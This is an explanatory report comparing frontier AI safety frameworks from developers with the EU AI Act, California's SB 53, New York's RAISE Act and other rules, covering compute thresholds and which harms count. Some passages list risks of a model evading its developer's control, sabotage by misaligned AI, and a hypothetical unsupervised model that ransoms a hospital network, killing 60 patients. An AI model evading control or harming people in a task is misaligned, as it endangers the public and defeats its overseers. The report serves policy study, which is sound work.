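# How AI developers and governments differ in managing frontier AI risk, and where their approaches conflict

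## What frontier AI risk management is and who sets the rules

Frontier AI risk management means identifying the severe harms that the most capable AI models could cause, judging how likely and how serious those harms are, and reducing the risk to a level that someone has decided to accept. These models are general-purpose, so the same model can write software, answer questions about virology and operate a computer for its user. Most of the concern is about help with biological or chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, and AI systems that escape human control.

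The companies that build frontier AI models set their own rules for managing risk in policies generally called safety frameworks. Governments have passed laws and issued official codes for the same models, mostly since 2025. Both groups borrow loosely from the much older practice of risk management in other industries.

### The cycle that other industries use

The general template for risk management is ISO 31000, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) that any organisation can apply, last revised in 2018. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) follows the standard in dividing risk management into five steps: planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation.

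Suppose a company makes an infusion pump, a device that drips medicine into a patient's vein. In planning, the company defines what the pump is for, who will use it and where, and writes down how much risk it will accept. Next it identifies what could go wrong, such as a valve wearing out or a nurse typing 50 instead of 5.0. It then analyzes each risk by estimating how often it will happen and how badly it will harm the patient, and evaluates the risk by comparing those estimates with the limit set in planning. If a risk exceeds the limit, the company mitigates it, perhaps with a better keypad or an alarm, and repeats the process until the remaining risk is acceptable. Throughout, it keeps records, consults the people affected and monitors how the pumps perform in hospitals.

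The order matters. A company that chooses its limit after seeing the estimates can always choose one that the product meets.

Standards bodies use the word "risk" in two ways. In ISO 31000, it means the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, which includes both missed sales targets and unexpected windfalls. In ISO/IEC Guide 51, which deals with safety, it means the probability and severity of harm to people. A company could manage risk diligently in the first sense while neglecting it in the second. Ziosi and colleagues give priority to the safety sense for frontier AI, and that is the relevant sense here.

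### How developers turned the cycle into "if-then"

For a pump, the analysis step relies on years of failure records, but no such records exist for an AI model that hasn't been built yet. In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*, Amodei (2023), the chief executive of Anthropic, a leading developer, said that the general improvement of AI models is predictable, but when a model will acquire a particular skill is not, and that some of these skills are dangerous. He compared this to a car industry in which each new car model had some chance of sprouting a rocket booster.

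Developers responded with promises that depend on what a model turns out to be capable of. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explains in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) that under such a promise, if a model has capability X, then protections Y must be in place, and the developer will delay releasing or even building the model until they are.

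His worked example starts from a "tripwire", the capability that triggers the promise. In this case, it is the ability to give a malicious person enough step-by-step advice that they have a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. A developer whose model can do this may offer it only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice. The developer must also store the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them, because anyone who holds the weights can undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. A developer who cannot do both should not release the model, or even keep it.

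A fuller plan for a company policy came from METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). METR is a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities; at the time it went by the name ARC Evals. It proposed five components, and most of them have a counterpart in the older cycle:

- *Limits*, the observations that would show it is unsafe to go on, do the job of the criteria that a pump maker writes down in planning.
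- *Evaluation*, the testing that should catch early warning signs, belongs to analysis.
- *Protections* are mitigation.
- *Response*, including readiness to pause, is the decision that follows evaluation in the ISO sense. (The two vocabularies collide here: AI developers say "evaluation" for a test of a model, while risk managers say it for the judgement on whether a risk is acceptable.)
- *Accountability* covers record-keeping, outside criticism and orderly changes to the policy.

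The risk management cycle estimates how likely and how severe a harm is, while an if-then commitment depends on whether a model has a given capability. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compared the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with the international standards. It found that the companies often did not state what they meant by risk, why they had set a threshold where they did, or how a test result translates into likelihood and severity. The companies' policies did better in other respects. They name particular dangers and the test results that should trigger action, and some provide for outsiders to stress-test a model, which the general standards rarely do. Capability is a sensible substitute for likelihood and severity when a harm has no precedent, but two companies with the same capability threshold may be accepting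 quite different amounts of risk.

METR hoped if-then commitments would appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and to those who thought it too early to worry, since each side could expect the tests to prove it right. But such commitments postpone the disagreement until a model approaches a capability threshold, when someone has to interpret the test results. Anthropic (2026), reviewing two and a half years of its own policy, reported that capability levels set in advance had proved "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests weren't enough to show that it was high.

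In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's policy called for stronger safeguards at that level.

### From company policies to laws

The first company policy was Anthropic's (2023) Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023, a week before METR published its general proposal. The British government was then preparing to host an international summit on AI safety and was urging developers to adopt what it called responsible capability scaling. Anthropic welcomed this policy in its statement *Responsible Capability Scaling*. OpenAI (2023) issued a trial version of its Preparedness Framework on 18 December, and Google DeepMind followed in 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework.

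Governments became involved in May 2024. At a second summit, held in Seoul, sixteen companies from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia signed the UK and South Korean governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and to set thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if no mitigation could keep its risks below the thresholds.

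This was a serious promise, but it left companies a lot of freedom in setting their thresholds. Each company can define them by model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, the setting in which people use the model, or other relevant factors. Outsiders, including home governments where appropriate, should have some say in the thresholds, and it should be possible to tell whether a model has crossed one. However, different companies' thresholds do not have to be on the same scale. At the same summit, 27 nations agreed to work on shared thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

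Nvidia, Magic and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.ai, joined in February 2025 (MLex, 2025), bringing the number of signatories to twenty. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with a published policy that December. The signatories missing from that list included IBM, Mistral AI, Samsung and all three Chinese signatories.

Binding rules, summarized by METR, came next. The European Union's AI Act has placed duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and its AI Office could enforce them from August 2026. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow on 1 January 2027, though Illinois's main requirements start a year later. Coverage depends mainly on the computing power used in training. The three American states share a test that differs from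 the EU's and, for most duties, also requires a minimum revenue.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research centre GovAI, describes the company frameworks as a foundation for the Californian, New York and European rules. That fits the American laws and the EU's Code of Practice better than it fits the AI Act itself, which the European Commission first proposed in 2021, before any company had a framework. In California, a large developer must publish its own framework and can be fined up to a million dollars for each breach of it, so companies write much of what the state enforces.

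Some developers now keep two sets of documents. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to show how its practices align with California and European law, and kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. Anthropic likewise has a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy.

| Author | Instrument | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy; Frontier Compliance Framework | Company policies |
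| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework; Frontier Governance Framework | Company policies |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | Company policy |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | Company policy |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | Company policy |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | Company policy |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | Company policy |
| Nvidia | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | Company policy |
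| Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | Company policy |
| G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework | Company policy |
| Naver | AI Safety Framework | Company policy |
| Magic | AGI Readiness Policy | Company policy |
| UK and South Korean governments, with the signatory companies | Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Voluntary pledge |
| European Union | AI Act | Law |
| Independent experts, for the European Commission | General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Official code, voluntary to sign |
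| California | SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act | Law |
| New York | RAISE Act | Law |
| Illinois | SB 315, the AI Safety Measures Act | Law |
| ISO, in part with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) | ISO 31000; ISO/IEC 23894; ISO/IEC 42001; ISO/IEC Guide 51 | Standards and guidance |
| US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary guidance |

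### Why the rules grew up apart

Company policies and laws differ partly because the companies wrote first. METR proposed such policies as a step that worried companies could take by themselves, and wrote that it did not intend them to replace regulation. Amodei called Anthropic's policy a prototype for regulation. So each company wrote for its own organisation and in its own terms. Anthropic ranked its models by "AI Safety Levels", OpenAI used "High" and "Critical" capability, and Google DeepMind used "Critical Capability Levels". Responsibility also differed, resting with a single officer at Anthropic and an advisory group at OpenAI. Legislators came later and had to write rules for companies that did not exist yet, in terms that a court could apply.

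None of the existing standards that might have given the companies a common approach fitted frontier AI well. The main AI standards, ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC 42001, date from 2023, and their drafters had narrow systems in mind, such as a program that reads X-rays or scores loan applications. Safety practice begins by defining what a product is for, which is easy for an X-ray reader. A general-purpose model has no single purpose, and the danger lies largely in uses that its maker never intended. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) judge that methods for anticipating those uses remain immature. Standards bodies also move slowly. ISO reviews its standards every five years, whereas Anthropic took its *Responsible Scaling Policy* from version 1.0 to version 3.4 (2026) in less than three years.

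The two traditions have begun to converge. OpenAI now lists ISO 42001 and the NIST framework among its influences, alongside METR's proposal. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published in September 2026, describes safety cases as something to build towards. A safety case is a structured argument, based on evidence, that a system is safe enough. The nuclear and aviation industries have long used them, but OpenAI concedes that it would be hard to make such arguments as rigorous for AI.

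The most basic reason the rules differ is probably that the science is unsettled. Aviation regulators who disagree about a wing can still agree on how to test its breaking point. Ziosi and colleagues find no comparable stable consensus on frontier AI, which they attribute to the speed of change. Anthropic's experience supports this. It backed a long laboratory trial of whether its models really helped with biological work, but more powerful models were available before studies of that kind could finish. Without an agreed measurement, each rule-maker has had to choose its own. As late as 30 November 2026, OpenAI was still proposing a starting point for shared safety standards in *People must remain in control of the future*.

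### Three ways in which two rules can stand to each other

Rules made by different bodies can be compatible, and people who complain about a "patchwork" of AI rules tend to conflate three situations that call for different remedies.

Two rules can *differ* without conflicting. If one food inspector requires a café's refrigerator to be at 8 degrees or below and another requires 5 or below, the owner can set it to 4 and satisfy both. The owner only has to follow the stricter rule, which is easy to identify, and the only added cost is the extra cooling.

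Two rules are *non-comparable* when nobody can tell which is stricter. For example, suppose one school sends home any child with a temperature above 38 degrees, and another sends home any child who seems too unwell to learn. Each school would keep some children the other would send home, such as a lively child with a fever or a miserable child without one. The strictness of the second rule also depends on the teacher. A cautious parent can still comply with both rules by keeping the child at home at the first sniffle, so this is mainly a problem for outsiders who want to know which school takes illness more seriously.

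Two rules *conflict* when meeting one hinders meeting the other. Suppose a fire officer tells a shopkeeper to leave the back door unlocked during opening hours, but the insurer insists that it stay locked. The shopkeeper cannot solve this by being more careful, because unlocking the door for fire safety makes burglary easier. Sometimes a different solution satisfies both rules, such as a door that opens only from the inside. The Seoul commitments contain a similar tension between transparency and safety, because publishing everything about a model's dangerous abilities and defences may also help an attacker. The commitments therefore allow companies to withhold information from the public if releasing it would increase risk, but companies should still share it with trusted bodies such as their home governments.

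## How governments decide which models and developers are covered

A developer has to reconcile two governments' rules only if both apply to it, and governments differ on which developers they cover. The EU and the three American states with frontier AI laws each set a threshold for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The EU's threshold is 10^25 FLOP, and the states' is ten times higher, at 10^26.

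The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give two ways to estimate a model's training compute. For many large language models, it is roughly six times the number of parameters (the model's weights) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with 500 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of data takes about 3×10^25 FLOP. A developer can also multiply the number of chips by their running time, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. Fifty thousand chips with a peak of 10^15 operations per second, running at 40% of that peak for 116 days, perform about 2×10^26 operations. The Commission allows an error of 30%, so a developer that reports 9×10^24 may have crossed the EU's threshold.

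### The European Union

The AI Act has two classes of general-purpose model. The Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Models that can only do a narrow task, such as transcribing speech, do not count as general-purpose. Developers of general-purpose models mostly must provide documentation and have a copyright policy. Only developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" must also assess and reduce severe risks.

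A model belongs to that smaller class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 51* still had this figure on 27 July 2026.

A developer can contest the presumption. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed or will cross the threshold, which may be before training ends. With the notification, it can argue that the model is an exception because it falls short of the most advanced ones, and support the argument with benchmark results or forecasts. The burden of proof lies with the developer, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. Pointing to good safeguards does not help, because the Commission's view is that a well-guarded model still poses risks that someone has to keep managing.

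The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The developer can ask it to reconsider after six months, but only with new reasons. All this is the Commission's reading of the Act, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

### California, New York and Illinois

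California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has two tiers of developer. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Both must publish basic facts about each new model and report serious incidents, but only large frontier developers must write, publish and follow a safety framework.

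McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that the compute threshold matches the one in Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. That order also set a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The states did not copy this second threshold, so a specialised model for designing viruses could fall outside all three laws.

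New York first based coverage on spending instead of revenue. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), which the legislature passed in June 2025, a model had to exceed 10^26 operations and cost more than 100 million dollars in computing, at market prices for cloud services. The duties applied to developers that had spent more than 100 million dollars in total on training such models. The bill also covered models made by distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, if the computing for the smaller model cost over five million dollars.

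Governor Hochul signed the bill that December but objected that it "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Amendments signed on 27 March 2026 replaced the test with California's. The amended law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has no distillation clause. It exempts the state's accredited universities for academic research, an exemption that SB 53 lacks, according to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (2025).

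The change from spending to revenue matters most for start-ups. A well-funded laboratory can spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training before it sells anything. The original New York bill would have imposed its full duties on such a laboratory, but the amended law puts it in the lighter tier until its revenue reaches the threshold. A spending test, however, becomes weaker as computing gets cheaper, because a training run of 10^26 operations will eventually cost less than 100 million dollars.

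The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* follows California's definitions almost word for word. None of the three laws is limited to local companies, and in practice they cover every major frontier developer in the world. New York's law applies to models developed, deployed or operating even partly in the state, and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* concludes that the laws reach any developer whose models people in these states can use.

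### South Korea, the United Kingdom and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, leaves the compute threshold to a presidential decree, which set it at 10^26 FLOP. To be covered, a system must meet this threshold as well as the decree's conditions on how advanced it is and how widely its risks could reach. Revenue and user numbers affect only whether a foreign company must appoint a representative in Korea.

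As of early 2026, the United Kingdom had no frontier AI statute, and so no legal definition of a covered model. Its AI Security Institute, a government body, tests new models by agreement with developers. China regulates services through its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023. These apply to anyone who offers a generative AI service to the public in mainland China, regardless of the model's compute. They do not cover a company that builds a model, however powerful, but never offers it to the public. Services that could sway public opinion need a security assessment and registration.

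### Fine-tuning, distillation, affiliates and internal use

Much of the work on a modern model happens after the first large training run, often at other companies. When a developer continues to train its own model, the EU and the American states both add the new compute to the old. When another company does the training, the EU's rule of thumb is that the company becomes responsible for the modified model only if it uses more than a third of the original compute. For a model that took 3×10^25 FLOP, the modification would need more than 10^25 FLOP, which the European Commission expects only in exceptional circumstances, according to its *General FAQ*. California and New York also seem to leave out a start-up that lightly adapts someone else's large model, because their definition of a frontier developer refers to the computing power that the person "has used, or intends to use".

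Distillation is harder to deal with because the smaller model gains abilities from a larger one without matching its training compute. The Commission counts the compute spent generating private training data, including data the developer discards, but not the compute that trained the larger model. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. The American laws do not mention distillation, so a distilled model presumably has to reach 10^26 operations on its own to be covered. In the EU, the Commission treats everything a developer does after the first large training run as part of the same model's life, and lists distillation among the techniques that make the boundary hard to draw. A small model that a company distills from its own covered model might therefore be covered too, while one that a rival distills from the same model would not.

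Corporate structure matters only in the states, which add up the revenue of every company under common control. A small laboratory owned by a conglomerate therefore counts as "large", while an independent laboratory with the same sales does not, even if a giant company holds a minority stake in it.

The regimes also differ on models that developers don't release. In the American states, a developer is covered once training begins, and a large developer's framework must address the risks of internal use. In the EU, the duties depend on placing a model on the market. The Commission treats internal use as placing a model on the market if the use is essential to a product or service for others, or if it affects people's rights in the Union. A laboratory that kept its best model only for research could argue that neither condition applies. New York's original bill would have gone further than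 either regime, since its definition of "deploy" included most uses by the developer.

### Four invented developers

Suppose that four companies offer their models in the EU, the three states and South Korea.

- *Alder* is an established software company with revenue of 2 billion dollars. Its model took 3×10^25 FLOP.
- *Birch* is a start-up with revenue of 100 million dollars. Its investors paid for a training run of 2×10^26 FLOP, which cost 300 million.
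- *Cedar* is a small independent company that distilled its model from Dogwood's. It used 3×10^24 FLOP, which cost six million dollars.
- *Dogwood* has revenue of 20 billion dollars and a model that took 5×10^26 FLOP.

| Developer | EU AI Act | California, Illinois and New York as amended | New York as first passed | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | Systemic-risk duties | Outside | Outside | Outside |
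| Birch | Systemic-risk duties | Lighter tier | Full duties | Inside if the decree's other conditions hold |
| Cedar | Documentation and copyright duties, unless the Commission designates the model | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| Dogwood | Systemic-risk duties | Full duties | Full duties | Inside if the decree's other conditions hold |

Alder has twenty times Birch's revenue but no obligations under frontier AI rules in the United States. Birch has trained a model with almost seven times as much compute as Alder used, but it does not have to publish a safety framework in any of the three states. The EU treats both developers the same way.

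Under the distillation clause in New York's first version, Cedar's model would have counted as a "frontier model", because the larger model qualified and the smaller one cost more than five million dollars. But Cedar had not spent 100 million dollars on training such models, so it was not a "large developer" and had no duties, which explains its place in the fourth column. Dogwood would have been covered for distilling its own model.

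For three of the four companies, the thresholds differ without conflicting. The EU's compute threshold of 10^25 is stricter than the American threshold of 10^26, so any model above the American threshold is also above the EU's. The exception would be Dogwood if it had a model that it never released, since the American laws would apply to that model and the EU's might not.

### Compute, size or use

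The AI Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The original proposal dealt with applications, and the chapter on general-purpose models was added during negotiations. The application rules ban some uses, impose strict duties on "high-risk" uses, and for others only require the company to tell people that they are dealing with AI.

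The two systems can classify the same technology differently. If a recruitment firm builds a tool for screening job applicants on Cedar's model, the tool is high-risk, even though the model was trained with far less than 10^25 FLOP. Birch's much more powerful model is not a high-risk application when offered as an ordinary chatbot, but it is subject to systemic-risk duties. If Birch sells its own screening tool, both sets of duties apply. The high-risk duties have been postponed to 2 December 2027 for most systems and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). South Korea has a similar class of "high-impact" uses alongside its compute test.

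Sorting models by use suits harms that arise in a known setting, such as an unfair rejection by an employer. It helps much less with a general-purpose model that could assist a terrorist, since no developer sells a model for that purpose. Sorting by the developer's size instead addresses who can afford to comply. California's legislature said it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but conceded in the same statute that their models may one day pose catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

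### Is compute a good proxy for danger?

Legislators chose compute largely because it is convenient. It combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in a single number, which developers know roughly before training starts because they have to reserve the chips. No test of a model's abilities can be run that early. Outsiders can also estimate compute to some extent. California's statute says that officials reviewing its definitions each year should look for these same qualities: criteria that are simple, can be determined early and can be verified by others. But the Commission itself calls compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities".

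The most familiar objection to compute thresholds is that training keeps getting more efficient. Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a result that once took 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold, would take about 4×10^23 three years later. Distillation, which trains a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, can reduce the compute further. Sara Hooker, a machine learning researcher, concluded in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the link between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast for fixed thresholds to work.

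Leading developers keep using more compute, so a fixed threshold also comes to cover models that are no longer exceptional. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the EU's threshold within months, and that experts and EU governments had urged an update. Fewer models pass the American threshold of 10^26 for now, but Crowell & Moring cite projections of about 30 models above it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

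These two complaints call for opposite changes to the threshold. As training becomes more efficient, the threshold should fall if the aim is to cover models that can do a certain amount of damage, but rise if the aim is to cover the leading models of the day. The EU has chosen the second aim. Its class consists of models that match "the most advanced", which the Commission confirms is not a fixed level of capability. This keeps the number of regulated companies manageable, but a model that could help someone make a weapon does not become safer when a better model comes out. Recital 111, in the Act's preamble, calls for adjusting the threshold to reflect better algorithms and hardware, but does not specify whether to raise or lower it.

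None of the Western thresholds counts the computation used when a model is run. Many current models work better when they spend longer on a question or when a user runs many copies together. A customer who lets a model work for a day instead of a minute may get much more out of it, with no change in training compute. A model below the threshold can therefore gain abilities after its developer has finished counting. The thresholds narrow this gap by including the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason at length, and the EU also includes the computation that goes into private training data.

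Defenders of compute thresholds mostly accept these points and answer that the number is only a first filter. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), recommend using compute to pick out the models that deserve a closer look, and other evidence to decide what their developers must do. This argument is good for the largest models, because the most expensive training runs still tend to produce the most capable models, and reviewing a harmless one takes little effort. It is weaker for models below the threshold, because the filter will miss any dangerous ones unless someone checks them too.

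The EU's law lets the Commission bring smaller models under its rules by designating them. Under the American state laws, no official can add a dangerous model below the threshold of 10^26 operations, and a developer above it cannot argue for an exemption. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, but only the legislature can make them. How well the Commission can use its power depends on the criteria for designating models. In an internal note from early 2026, the Commission planned to review the compute threshold that year but did not prioritize work on the systemic-risk criteria, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

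## Which harms each approach counts

Nearly all the frameworks and laws list biological and chemical weapons among the harms they cover, and most list cyberattacks. They differ over whether to include manipulation, whether speeding up AI research is itself a danger, and how many people a harm must hurt before it counts.

The lists also change quickly. METR's December 2025 survey of company policies cites a version of Anthropic's policy that is now out of date. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is older than that version, and OpenAI is replacing it. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company thought the framework, most of which dates from 2023, no longer fitted its models. OpenAI still used it to classify Astra two weeks later.

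The table therefore gives the date of each version. The entries for Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia describe policies from 2025. The entry for Google DeepMind describes the April 2026 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*. OpenAI has two rows because its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for Californian and European rules, has a different list of harms. China's AI Safety Governance Framework is guidance from a national standards committee and has no legal force. "CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

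| Author, version and date | CBRN weapons | Cyberattacks | Manipulation | Loss of control | Automated AI research | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice (July 2025) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | As a source of risk | Developers must look for further risks |
| California's SB 53 (in force January 2026); New York and Illinois similar | Yes | Only by a model acting without human oversight | No | Yes | No | Murder, assault, extortion or theft by an unsupervised model |
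| China's framework, 2.0 (September 2025) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not separately | Bias, job losses, dependence on AI and more |
| Anthropic, 3.4 (July 2026) | Chemical and biological | No | No | Yes, as sabotage by misaligned AI | Yes | Automated research in fields such as weapons and energy |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025) | Chemical and biological; nuclear and radiological under study | Yes | No | Under study | Yes | |
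| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | Yes | Yes | Yes, "exploratory" | Yes | Within loss of control | |
| Google DeepMind, 3.1 (April 2026) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, as misalignment | Yes | |
| Meta, 1.1 (February 2025) | Chemical and biological | Yes | No | No | No | |
| Microsoft (February 2025) | Yes | Yes | No | As advanced autonomy | Within advanced autonomy | |
| Amazon (February 2025) | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | |
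| xAI (August 2025) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | |
| Nvidia (early 2025) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Unlawful discrimination at scale |

Automating AI research does not directly hurt anyone, but Anthropic includes it in its list of harms because it could make AI improve so quickly that all the other threats arrive close together. OpenAI worries that its oversight could not keep up. The state laws define harms by their results, so faster research counts under them only if it leads to one of the listed disasters.

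### What makes a harm catastrophic or systemic

California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars in damage to or loss of property. The harm must come from a single incident, in which the model does one of these things:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon;
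- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The statute excludes harm from information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. New York's original bill set the casualty threshold at 100, but the amended law adopted California's threshold of 50. Illinois also adopted that number.

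The definition leaves out some harms that exceed its numerical thresholds. If a chatbot encouraged a thousand vulnerable people to kill themselves and they did, none of the deaths would qualify, because each would be a separate incident. A power cut that cost businesses three billion dollars but broke nothing might not count as damage to property. A gang that directs a model step by step through an attack on a hospital's network is supervising it, so the condition about human oversight seems to put the attack outside the clause on cyberattacks. Company frameworks, by contrast, treat help for criminals as a large part of cyber risk.

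The EU's AI Act sets no numerical threshold for harm. It defines a systemic risk as one specific to the most capable general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of their foreseeable effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread at scale. The Code of Practice names four risks that every signatory must assess: CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Signatories must then look for others, and the Code's examples include risks to public mental health, privacy and the environment. The thousand suicides could count as a systemic risk under this approach. Because the definition is so broad, a developer can't be sure in advance that its own list of risks is complete.

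Companies set a much higher threshold for harm than California does. OpenAI calls a harm "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. If "thousands" starts at 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" at 200 billion, OpenAI's threshold is about 40 times California's for people and 200 times for money.

Anthropic's bar is higher still. It says it uses "catastrophic risk" in the plain meaning of the words, for harms such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". In a footnote, it declines to adopt any statutory definition and leaves SB 53's to a separate compliance document. The policy gives a point of comparison only for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, which must be able to cause consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse. The World Health Organization has recorded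 more than seven million deaths from COVID-19, about 140,000 times California's figure.

A company's paraphrase of the statute can slightly change which harms count. California's statute counts serious injuries as well as deaths, whereas OpenAI's document for regulators mentions risks of "greater than 50 fatalities", though only as an example of the severe harms it covers. An attack that killed ten people and blinded two hundred would meet California's threshold but not OpenAI's figure.

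### An attack that kills 60 people

Suppose a man with a chemistry degree gets expert-level help from a model, makes a poison gas and releases it in a railway station, killing 60 people. California would count this as a catastrophic harm, provided he couldn't easily have found the same help elsewhere. In the EU, chemical attacks are on the Code's list, and the number of deaths doesn't decide whether an attack counts. The attack falls far below OpenAI's threshold of "thousands", and it would not destabilize any global system, which is the scale Anthropic has in mind.

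The companies might still act on such a model. OpenAI uses its figure to choose which kinds of capability to track, and chemical weapons are already among them. Its policy calls for safeguards once a model meaningfully helps people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, however many people a particular attack would kill. A model that could help this man could probably help others, so it may well have reached that level. Anthropic has a similar threshold, but only for known weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages", and it does not say how large those damages must be.

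The gap matters more when a harm is both too small for a developer's policy and outside its categories. Suppose instead that someone tells a model to make money and leaves it alone for a week. The model locks a hospital group's computers and demands a ransom, and 60 patients die. California's definition clearly covers this, because an unsupervised model has committed both a cyberattack and extortion. OpenAI would at least have tested the model's hacking ability under its cyber category. Anthropic's policy has no cyber category, and its category for misaligned AI covers sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially and irreversibly more likely, which a ransom demand would be very unlikely to do.

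These definitions differ but don't conflict. A developer can assess risks down to California's threshold of 50 casualties to comply with the law and still keep a policy about much larger disasters. But "catastrophic risk" now has at least two meanings, sometimes within one company, so the public learns little from a statement that a model's catastrophic risk is low unless they also know which meaning applies.

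### The dispute over manipulation

OpenAI's trial framework, issued in December 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four categories. The highest level described a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. By spring 2025, OpenAI had rated some recent models "medium" for persuasion, as Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) noted. OpenAI removed the category that April.

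OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) said that it would handle persuasion by other means. These are its published rules for how models should behave, limits on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of influence operations. The framework itself adds that many of the problems need solutions from society as a whole and that persuasion does not fit the criteria for inclusion. Under those criteria, a risk must be:

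- *plausible*, with an identifiable path from the capability to severe harm;
- *measurable*, so that tests can track it;
- *severe*, on the scale of thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars;
- *net new*, meaning that nobody could cause the same harm, at that scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021;
- *instantaneous or irremediable*, so that the harm is either felt at once or beyond repair.

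OpenAI does not say which of these criteria persuasion fails. Measurability can hardly be the only problem, since the company had been rating its models. Severity and the last criterion are more likely obstacles. Propaganda usually works slowly, and its damage is hard to express in deaths or dollars. But if a foreign government used a model to swing an election, the country could not easily rerun it years later, so at least some manipulation looks irremediable.

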